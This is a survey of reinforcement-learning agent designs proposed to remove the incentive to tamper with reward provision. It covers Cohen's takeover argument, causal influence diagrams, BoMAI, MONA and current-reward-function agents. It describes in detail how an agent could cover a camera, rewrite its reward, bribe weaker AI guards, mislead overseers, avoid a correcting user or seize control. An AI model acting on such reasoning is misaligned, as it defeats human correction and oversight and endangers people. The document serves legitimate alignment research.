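# Agent designs claimed to remove the incentive to intervene in reward provision

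## The argument these designs are meant to escape

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. The agent chooses actions and receives observations, along with a number, called the reward, that represents how well it is doing. Over time it learns how its actions affect later rewards, and it picks the actions that it predicts will bring the most reward. The problem predates electronic computers. In 1933, as Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter recount in The Conversation, the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor should divide patients between two untested treatments to cure as many as possible. Choosing a treatment was the action, and a cure was the reward.

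A policy is the rule an agent acts by, which gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. A world-model is a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards. Programmers can supply the world-model for chess because its rules are fixed, but nobody has such a program for the real world, so an agent that works there has to learn its model from experience. The horizon is how far ahead an agent counts rewards when it chooses an action. With a horizon of one step, it considers only the next reward, while with a horizon of years it may go a long time without reward to get a large one later.

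Every reward reaches an agent through a physical process called reward provision, in which a person judges the work or a sensor measures it, a cable carries the result, and a memory cell stores it. An agent intervenes in reward provision when it acts on this process to get high reward without doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. Researchers also call this wireheading or reward tampering. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, AI Magazine, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward would do this. Cohen and Hutter's public summary adds that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. Researchers have proposed several agent designs as exceptions, and Cohen's research is mostly a search for more, according to *Michael Cohen*, a profile by the research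 organisation LawZero.

### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Cohen explains the argument at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He starts with the deliberately generous assumption that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. The designers want an agent that makes the number go up, so they point a camera at the box, and a text-recognition program reads the digits and sends the result to the agent as its reward.

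As long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, several world-models fit everything the agent has observed. In the distal model, reward equals the number the box displays. In the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera sees. ("Distal" and "proximal" mean far from and near to the agent's own computation.) Other models equate reward with something nearer still, such as the number in the cable or the value in the memory cell.

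The agent can test the two models by covering the camera's view with a sheet of paper that has a 1 written on it. If the box displays 0.7, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.7 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the distal model. The result could hardly have been different, since the agent gets whatever number passes through the camera. In their abstract, Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to tell a message from the thing it refers to. When people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfied them, the agent may conclude that the sending itself was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that."

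The magic box rules out the usual diagnosis, that the designers chose a bad measure. In a well-known case of a bad measure, a boat in a video game circles to collect items and never finishes the race. Cohen dislikes the common name for such cases, specification gaming, because it suggests that more careful thought about the reward would have fixed everything. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for exploiting a flawed reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly separates wireheading, in which the agent interferes with the measuring, from other reward hacking. It argues that a better-specified reward helps when the measure is poor, but that preventing interference calls for an agent that cannot control its reward signal.

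If an agent that had settled on the proximal model merely held up a sheet of paper or overwrote the memory cell, the operators would notice and switch the machine off. An agent with a long horizon scores a plan by the reward it brings over the whole period, so the best plans also prevent anyone from undoing the interference. Cohen thinks that in practice this means taking over the world. The incentive would remain even then, because using more energy to cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises the expected total, whether the remaining threat is a person or a comet. People need that energy too, for growing food among other things. In evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), Cohen compared the ordinary case to training a dog with treats, which works until the dog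 finds the cupboard, and the dangerous case to training a bear in the woods, which would take the bag of treats by force.

### Six assumptions

The conclusion covers only agents and settings that meet certain conditions. Cohen lists six in the Hear This Idea interview.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To score well it has to spend the early rounds of every game guessing what earns points and checking the guesses.
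2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so pays for information when the information is worth more than it costs. If one hypothesis were a billion times likelier than its rival and only five rewards remained, a test would be a waste. With two comparable hypotheses and a long future, a cheap test is the right move.
3. The agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
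4. Experiments cost little compared with the reward at stake.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take over, and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people who would try to stop it.

Assumptions 1 to 4 take the argument as far as the sheet of paper and the proximal model, and assumptions 5 and 6 extend it to the agent securing control of its reward. Cohen thinks 4 and 6 are very likely to hold. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to satisfy 2, but does not think this is inevitable.

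Assumption 3 depends on the setting more than the others do, and it can fail in chess. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes Earth, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that follows the result the computer reports. A rational agent would spend no effort on the more complicated hypothesis, and it is hard to see how it could test that hypothesis with pawn moves anyway. The difference in complexity nearly disappears once the agent's work already requires it to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them, because the proximal model then adds almost nothing to what the agent must represent.

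One of the interviewers proposed teaching the agent the difference. The designers could cover the camera themselves a few times during training and press a button that means "this reward does not count." Cohen replied that the proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button," which is slightly more complicated but just as wrong from the designers' point of view. He left open whether enough measures like this could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and said he would like others to find out.

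Assumptions 5 and 6 have less support. An interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but argued that an agent much cleverer than its opponents would succeed if there is a way to do it, and that other AI systems would not stop it. If the designers used somewhat weaker reinforcement learners as guards, the stronger agent could offer each guard maximal reward for ever in exchange for doing nothing, and the designers could not make a better offer. Cohen repeated this point to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, as an objection to plans in which weaker AI agents oversee stronger ones. The objection applies only to guards that seek reward themselves.

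The argument does not depend on numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, infers their goal and pursues it. It too can read its evidence in two ways: the people acted to bring about good things, or they acted to have human-like actions recorded in the agent's machine. Cohen thinks the second reading may be easier for an agent to dismiss than its counterpart in reinforcement learning, but he sees the same problem. The version of the abstract in the British Library's record of the paper, by Cohen and colleagues, extends the argument to approximate solutions of assistance games, in which an agent helps a person whose goal it has to work out. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) go further in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, arguing that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

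Another objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner, in "Reward is not the optimization target," and others after him point out that training uses reward to select among policies, and that the selected policy need not represent reward, let alone pursue it. An interviewer gave the example of a breeder who keeps choosing the pup that does a trick best, whose descendants will do the trick without ever having heard of a prize. Cohen replies that an agent that has to learn its goal on the job, as in the series of video games, must treat some observation as evidence about that goal, and can act on the equipment that supplies it. He also finds it implausible that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. If a program "just wants to win at chess," he would say that assumption 3 has failed, which takes an enormous built-in bias towards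 one hypothesis. Humans seem to be a counterexample, since evolution selected them for reproduction and most of them pursue other things. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and learns only from what has actually happened, while a learning algorithm with a world-model can also train on simulated situations. His replies are strongest for agents that keep learning their goal while they work, and weaker for a system that receives no reward after training. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found that training did produce small agents that went for the signal even where finishing the task was the better choice.

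### Which step each design denies

Cohen encourages researchers to look for agents that break one or more of the six assumptions, and he gives some examples. A short horizon breaks assumption 4, because a test then takes up a large share of the horizon. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room, and ending the agent's episode before the door opens, would probably break assumption 5. He also says he has designed an agent for which assumption 2 fails. He does not name it there, but the description fits the pessimistic agent he discusses later, which values each plan by its worst outcome among the world-models it still finds plausible and asks a mentor (a trusted person) to act when every option looks bad.

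Other designs reject an unlisted assumption of the argument, that the agent searches for whatever actions bring the most future reward. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that his warning does not apply to systems that only predict, and Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend that view against six published arguments. A quantilizer optimises only within limits. It samples at random from the best fraction of what a trusted, usually human-like policy would do.

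Two further families keep the search for good outcomes but change how the agent scores them. A current-reward-function agent rates possible futures with the reward function it has now, so a future in which someone has rigged the function gets no higher score as a result. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analyses when a reinforcement learner has a reason to tamper. Agents in the second family learn their goal from evidence, under a rule that stops their own actions from influencing what they learn. An agent with a fixed utility function, a permanent rule for scoring outcomes, is similar. But when Cohen restated his assumptions for the Center for AI Policy, he included agents whose utility depends on their observations, so fixing the function achieves little if it scores the number the camera sees.

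### The camera problem

Numbers make it easier to compare the designs. Take an agent that has already settled on the proximal model and has T days left in which reward counts. Honest work keeps the box at 0.7 and pays 0.7 a day. Interfering with the camera takes s days of preparation, during which the agent earns nothing. After that it receives 1 a day with probability p, or nothing at all if the attempt fails and the operators shut it down. Honest work is worth 0.7T in total, and interference has an expected value of p(T − s), so interference pays when

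p(T − s) > 0.7T.

If p is 0.7 or less, no horizon is long enough. If p is above 0.7, interference pays once T exceeds ps/(p − 0.7), which gives these break-even horizons:

| Chance of success p | 10 days of preparation | 1 day of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never pays | never pays |
| 0.75 | 150 days | 15 days |
| 0.9 | 45 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 | about 33 days | about 3.3 days |

With p = 0.9, s = 10 and a year remaining, honest work brings 255.5 and interference brings 319.5. With thirty days remaining, honest work brings more, 21 compared with 18 for interference.

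The same figures show that the argument needs little curiosity from the agent. Before the test, the agent is unsure which model is right. Suppose it would lose one day's reward by holding up the sheet of paper, and nobody would notice. If the proximal model turned out to be correct, the agent could switch to interference and gain about 64 over the remaining 364 days. The test therefore has a higher expected reward than continuing to work if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above roughly 1.1%. With 46 days left, the test is never worth running, because interference would only break even over the days that remained after it. A chess program that gave the proximal model one chance in a billion would not run the test at any horizon it is likely to have.

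In this calculation, a more capable agent has a higher p and a lower s. Assumptions 5 and 6 amount to the claim that p approaches 1 as the agent improves, and a sceptic about the whole argument can be read as saying that p will stay below 0.7. The arithmetic cannot settle that dispute, but it makes it possible to ask the same four questions about each design.

1. Is the incentive absent in fact, or only in the agent's beliefs? The chess program would still collect more reward if it seized the computer that scores the game; it merely gives that possibility no weight. An agent in a room that none of its actions can reach beyond has nothing outside to gain. A design may lower the true p or shorten T, or it may leave both alone and have the agent calculate with a p of 0.5 when the true value is 0.9. In the last case the protection lasts as long as the error does.
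2. What have its designers proved, and under which assumptions? A theorem about an idealised agent with unlimited computing power may say little about a neural network that somebody trained to resemble it.
3. What does the agent give up? Honest work at 0.7 a day is the benchmark. A safe design may earn less than that, take up a person's time, or be unable to do tasks that run for months.
4. What changes as p rises and s falls? A thirty-day horizon removes the incentive at every value of p when preparation takes ten days. When preparation takes one day, the same horizon stops working as soon as p passes about 0.72.

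## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

Whether an agent gains anything by interfering with its reward depends on which parts of the world its actions can change and which of those parts affect its score. A causal influence diagram is a drawing of these relations. It combines the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl with influence diagrams, which decision analysts draw to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses causal influence diagrams to predict what a system trained to maximise an objective would do.

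### Nodes and arrows

A diagram has three kinds of node. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Diamond utility nodes stand for the quantities the agent is scored on, and the agent makes its choices to maximize their expected sum. Round chance nodes stand for all other variables.

A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may affect the second. Dotted arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent knows when it makes that decision. Its policy can depend only on that information. The arrows never form a loop.

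*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who has to decide whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. In the diagram, arrows run from the decision to attendance, from attendance to the test results, and directly from the decision to the test results. Another arrow runs from student illness to attendance. The lecturer has also seen the reviews of a recent paper, so an information link runs from the reviews to the decision.

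The diagram shows only which nodes may affect which others. Calculating anything also requires a function for each node that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random input. The diagram and the functions together make up a structural causal influence model. Many models fit the same diagram, which limits what one can conclude from the diagram alone.

### The path criterion

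An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision can change its utility by way of X. To make this exact, suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Now give X the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let everything else respond to the decision the agent really made. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

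E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that inspecting the diagram can replace most of this calculation. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

The "only if" half is called soundness. If the diagram has no path from the decision through X to a utility node, then no model that fits the diagram contains the incentive, because either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. The "if" half is called completeness. If there is such a path, one can choose functions for the nodes so that the incentive appears, so no test that uses the diagram alone can be better.

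Even when a graphical criterion is complete, a path may bring no incentive, because a node's function may ignore one of the arrows into it. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, therefore use diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

In the lecture example, attendance lies on a path from the decision to the test results. Illness affects attendance but is not on such a path, because the lecturer cannot influence it. The paper reviews are not on one either, because they affect nothing the lecturer is scored on. Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive to influence a variable whenever it would benefit from being able to set it at will. A chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though none of its moves can cause this. Requiring the path to start at the decision excludes such cases.

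### The camera problem as a diagram

The choice of a plan for the whole T days can count as one decision. The other nodes are the number on the box, the camera's view (clear or covered), the number the camera reads, the operators' choice to leave the agent running or shut it down, and the total reward, which is the utility node. Three routes lead from the plan to the reward:

- plan → box → camera reading → reward
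- plan → camera's view → camera reading → reward
- plan → camera's view → operators → reward

The first route to the reward is honest work, and the second is covering the camera with a sheet of paper. The third runs through the operators, who shut the agent down if they discover a covered camera, so the diagram also admits an incentive to control them. Both the honest and the dishonest route pass through the camera reading, so removing the agent's incentive to control the reading would also remove its reason to work. A design therefore has to deal with the camera's view.

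In the first section's example, with a 0.9 chance of success, ten days of preparation and a year remaining, interference is the best plan and is worth 319.5. If the agent kept that plan but the camera had the clear view that honest work would have left, the agent's reward would fall to 0, assuming the box shows 0 when no work is done, because the agent is not working. The two values differ, so the incentive exists under the definition.

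With thirty days remaining, honest work is the best plan and yields 21. If the agent worked honestly but the camera had the view that interference would have produced, the agent would collect 0.7 a day for ten days, then 1 a day for twenty days with probability 0.9, for an expected total of 25. The increase counts as an incentive, even though interfering is not the best plan over thirty days, because the definition isolates one channel and leaves out the ten days of work that the agent would lose by using it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. For someone judging a design, a missing path is more useful than a calculation that interference yields less than honest work, because that result changes as the agent gets better at interfering, whereas a path that really is missing stays missing at every value of p and s.

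The designs change the diagram in different places:

| Design | Change to the diagram | Routes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed agent | No arrow from the outside world to the current episode's rewards | Any route inside the room |
| Short-sighted agent | Later rewards are no longer utility nodes | Any route that pays within the horizon |
| Current-reward-function agent | No arrow from a rewritten reward function to the score | The camera's view, if the function reads the camera |
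| Agent with a goal it cannot influence | No arrow from the plan to what the agent learns about its goal | Any route to the goal as learned, including a bad one |
| Imitation learner | The utility node becomes the match with what a person did | Any route from its output to the record of what the person did |
| Quantilizer | None | All three, with a limited search for the best plan |
| Pessimistic agent | None | All three, with each plan valued at its worst plausible outcome |

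The box is the only one of these that works by physically blocking an arrow.

### Taking a path out of the objective

A design can also leave a causal arrow in place but exclude the effects that pass along it from the agent's objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents this as a general training method for "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since most people would not want a company to specify the right ones. The equipment that delivers a reward also qualifies, because even designers who know exactly what to reward can't enforce the rule once the agent has changed the equipment.

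The designers first draw the diagram and mark the delicate variables. They choose a default action, such as honest work, and estimate how the delicate variables would develop under it. They then score each action with the delicate variables held at those estimated values, while everything else responds to the action as usual. The agent maximises U(a, Z_ā), where a is the action, ā is the default action and Z_ā is the delicate state under the default. The diagram for this objective has no arrow from the action to the delicate state, so by the path criterion the agent has no incentive to control that state.

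In the camera problem, the designers would score the interference plan as if the camera's view had stayed clear. The plan then earns nothing, compared with 255.5 for a year of honest work. The score no longer depends on the chance of success p, so an agent gains nothing from becoming better at covering cameras, though it can still cover them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way brings a reward of 1 and the short way brings 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short way, because it ignores only its own influence on the person's position.

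The same behaviour can be a problem with a camera. Suppose the designers use the camera's present view as the default, and a sheet of paper showing a 1 blows over the lens. The agent would then score 1 a day whatever it did, so it would have no reason to work or to remove the paper. Using the original, clear view as the default avoids this.

The method requires designers to have the right diagram, with every delicate variable marked. If they hold the camera's view fixed and forget the memory cell, the path through the memory cell remains. They also have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult when it consists of someone's beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is partly a moral question.

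Estimating the default is harder still because, except for effects over a single time step, no experiment can measure the quantity the method needs. The robust part of the world would have to respond to the agent's actual action where it affects the reward and, at the same time, to the default action where it affects the delicate state. A simulator can compute both responses, but designers without one need further assumptions. They can simulate a trusted policy, write down a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freeze it at a recorded value. Errors in these estimates make the objective less accurate but do not restore the incentive, as long as the estimates do not depend on the agent's action.

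Several older proposals are special cases of this method. A current-reward-function agent holds the delicate state fixed, and some agents that learn a goal they cannot influence use an estimate of what would have happened under another policy. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied the method to a war game in which one player sends signals to another. With the path from the signaller's decision to the other player's decision removed, the signaller optimized only the utility it got directly from its own choice, and its best policy was to signal honestly.

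### Harm without an incentive

An agent can affect a variable that it has no incentive to control. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob knew the car would burn, but no arrow leads from the car to anything he is scored on, so he has no control incentive on it and, by the paper's definition, did not intend to destroy it. Under the paper's test, Bob intended a result if he would find another action just as good once that action was guaranteed to have the same result. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway, but he would still want the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, since he would still need it to get the money.

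Farquhar, Carey and Everitt measured preference drift in a simulated recommendation system, in which users gradually become more interested in whatever topics they are shown. Their objective, which treated users' preferences as delicate, slowed the drift without meaningfully harming accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

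Removing an agent's incentive to control a variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do damage. One harmful accident shows that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. Reward equipment is a fairly favourable case because an agent might knock the camera over while moving boxes, but it is unlikely to make the camera read 1 every day by accident.

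### The designers' diagram and the agent's beliefs

Even if the designers draw the causal diagram correctly, the agent may act on a different one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe this problem in their own design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI works in a sealed room and counts only the current episode's reward. In their diagram, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards it is trying to maximise. But the agent has to learn its world-model. It might settle on a proximal model, in which its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and work out that it could trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters that memory cell. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter conclude that "nice" properties of a diagram do not immediately show that the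 agent behaves "nicely", so they add a condition on the agent's beliefs.

The error can also run the other way. The chess program could seize the computer but gives that possibility no weight, so the path exists in the world but is missing from the program's model. Ward and colleagues separate the two readings with an old example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian's death leads to what Louis wants in an accurate diagram but not in the diagram that matches his beliefs, and he did not intend the death.

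Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that there are limits to what designers can learn about an agent's beliefs by watching it. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. They construct two world-models that give the same predictions for every outcome seen in training. If another drug then holds the patients' blood pressure constant, a different treatment is better under each model.

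Their main theorem gives an exact condition for ruling out a decision in new circumstances, and every term in it can be computed from past behaviour. If the new circumstance was always present in training, the condition only compares average results already observed. The rarer the circumstance was, the harder the condition is to meet, and if it almost never occurred, the condition rules out nothing. The camera is never covered in honest training, so the record cannot be used to tell whether the agent would keep working for the number on the box if it were.

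Deliberate tests can reveal more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem about an agent that stays close to optimal under every local change to its environment. For almost all diagrams that satisfy certain regularity conditions, observers can use the agent's choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact if the agent is perfectly optimal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can handle a wide range of tasks, though it covers only fully observed environments and leaves open whether the agent uses the model to plan. *Discovering Agents* (2022) provides algorithms that build a diagram from experiments or check a proposed one. These results suggest that designers should cover the camera themselves and see what the agent does. But the most informative test gives a capable agent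 a real opportunity to take control of its reward, and the designers may not be able to undo the result.

### Several decisions and trained models

The path criterion covers one decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that a series of decisions can be reduced to a single decision by assuming a policy for all the later ones, but the answer may then depend on that assumption. Suppose an agent decides today whether to test the camera with a sheet of paper, and next week whether to interfere. If the designers assume that it will work honestly next week whatever it learns, the test is useless to it, so the agent has no incentive to run it today. The agent does have an incentive if they assume that it will act on the result.

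Other work studies how decisions depend on each other. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) adapts a graphical test from game theory that can show when the best rule for one decision does not depend on the rule for another. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers several agents and adds a node for each agent's decision rule, so the diagram shows which rules respond to which. These relations can form loops, such as when two agents adapt to each other. Such results would help with the case of a strong agent and its weaker guards, but they concern which rules depend on each other, not which variables an agent has an incentive to control.

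In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the criterion to each action in a sequence separately. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an agent on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The researchers prove that such an agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but none on later states and rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has control incentives on all of them. The diagram still has a path from the agent's action to the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

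They also trained language models to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass them. Their method produced a model that scored lower on the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. They stress that the theorem concerns what training encourages, so a model that has picked up some other goal may still carry out a multi-step plan that its training never rewarded.

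*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a language model agent that first writes out a causal influence diagram of its task, then consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect and correct the diagram. As with BoMAI, there is still the question of whether the diagram matches what actually drives the agent's choices, and the model's having drawn it doesn't show that it does.

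## Agents that judge the future by their current reward function

Designers could give an agent a fixed utility function before it starts work, so that it never has to learn its goal from reward. But if the function scores camera readings, the agent can still satisfy it by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Such a design has to protect both the function and the information that goes into it.

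### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device, the delusion box, that gives an agent full control over its own senses. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the world and a program for the box to run. The program transforms each observation from the world before the agent receives it. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged.

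They asked what four agents would do with the box. All four are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives the simpler ones more weight.

A reward-maximising agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 for ever. It does so, at the latest, once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. In the camera problem, r is 0.7 a day, so the threshold is about 0.77. Ring and Orseau derived this bound by comparing the least the agent could get by using the box with the most it could get by leaving it alone, which is 0.7 if the box exists and 1 if it does not. If leaving the box alone yields 0.7 in both cases, a probability just above 0.7 is enough.

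A goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached a set goal. Although its utility function is fixed, it uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that scores points for predicting its next observation makes the box output something predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out hypotheses about the world, has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, though it is of little help to someone who wants an agent to increase a reward they have chosen.

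Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives nothing. The reward-maximising agent, with its delusion box set to 1, now earns full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. This supports the first section's claim that an agent would work to defend a reward it had secured. For most of these results, they offer "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs.

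### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) attributed the problem to utility functions that score observations. He pointed out that people often judge things they cannot see. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Watching a film would show him false images without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

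His agent works in two steps. From its history of actions and observations it infers the most probable model of its environment. It then computes utility from the states of things inside that model, including things it cannot see at the moment. If h is the history, q the model and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over every z.

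The history has to include the agent's own actions. An agent that knows it put a picture over the lens can discount the picture, which it couldn't do if it scored observations alone.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a switch that keeps its position for four time steps and is then set at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the switch's position. It can watch the switch or use a "delusion box" to feed itself a false view. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that permanently replaces its view can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

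Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. An agent can also lose its reason to keep its senses intact. If the environment is fully predictable and the agent has learned it perfectly, further observations add nothing to its score, though it still has no reason to deceive itself.

### One subscript

An agent can also alter the reward function itself, which turns information into a number. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, treat this as a separate problem from feeding the function false information. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Designers can isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways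 around most defences, so they look for a design that gives the agent no incentive to tamper.

Suppose that S_t is the state of the world at step t, Θ_t is the reward function stored in the machine at that step, and m is the last step. At step k, a standard reinforcement learner chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m).

A current-reward-function agent maximises

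R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The standard learner scores each future state with the reward function that will be in the machine at that time. If it rewrites the function to always return 1, every future state gets a perfect score. The current-reward-function agent scores the same states with the function it has now. It cannot change how that function affects its present decision, because the function was already in place when it began to choose.

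The agent predicts the states of the world that each available policy would bring about, scores those states with its current reward function, and adds up the scores. It then takes the first action of the best policy, and at the next step it repeats the process with whatever reward function it has by then. The standard learner, by contrast, predicts the rewards it will receive. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of using the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

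An earlier proof covers agents that can make any change to themselves at any time. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three ways to value a plan:

| Agent | Scores the future with | Assumes later actions will follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Either its present or its later policy | Rewrites the function to give full marks to everything |
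| Ignorant | The function it has now | Its present policy | Does not care whether it modifies itself |
| Realistic | The function it has now | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its own utility function by typing a command. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent does not, because it foresees that its later self would be satisfied with any position and stop trying to win, which would score poorly under its current utility function.

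Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that any policy an optimal realistic agent switches to will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those of the policy it started with. This holds along the course of events that actually happens, and it assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility functions depend on which modifications it has made. Hibbard had shown that an agent keeps its policy if it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties. They add that the agent could still hack the chess program to report wins, since that changes the utility function's input, not the function itself.

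### Planning for a new goal, or ignoring it

Operators may have good reasons to change a reward function, so an agent's goal may change over time. An agent whose goal changes can undo its own work, which researchers call time-inconsistency (TI). Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the agent, named for how they treat TI. A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve the later function and plans accordingly, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep choosing every action by its current function.

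Their test case is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the function they first installed wrongly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two special tiles that switch the value of rocks or of diamonds between +1 and −1. Everitt and colleagues worked out what an optimal agent of each kind would do:

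| Agent | The user | The special tiles | What it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Does not let a correction stand | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids | Avoids | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Does not avoid | Leaves alone | Diamonds |

The TI-considering agent does not tamper in the usual sense, but it has a reason to walk around the user to avoid being corrected. Its current reward function mistakenly values rocks, and a corrected agent would stop fetching them. The TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, and once the user has corrected it, it fetches diamonds.

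Both results need assumptions that a designer could easily overlook. The stored function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It must also score states of the world and attach no value to which function the machine holds later. Under these conditions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function. The result for a TI-considering agent also requires that the function's contents carry no information about how the world behaves, and even then the agent has a reason to preserve the function.

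The assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. An agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. If operators inspect the stored function and give more freedom to agents whose functions look right, the function is no longer private, and either kind of agent could gain by changing it. A TI-considering agent might also change its function to see how the user reacts, if it could learn something useful from the reaction.

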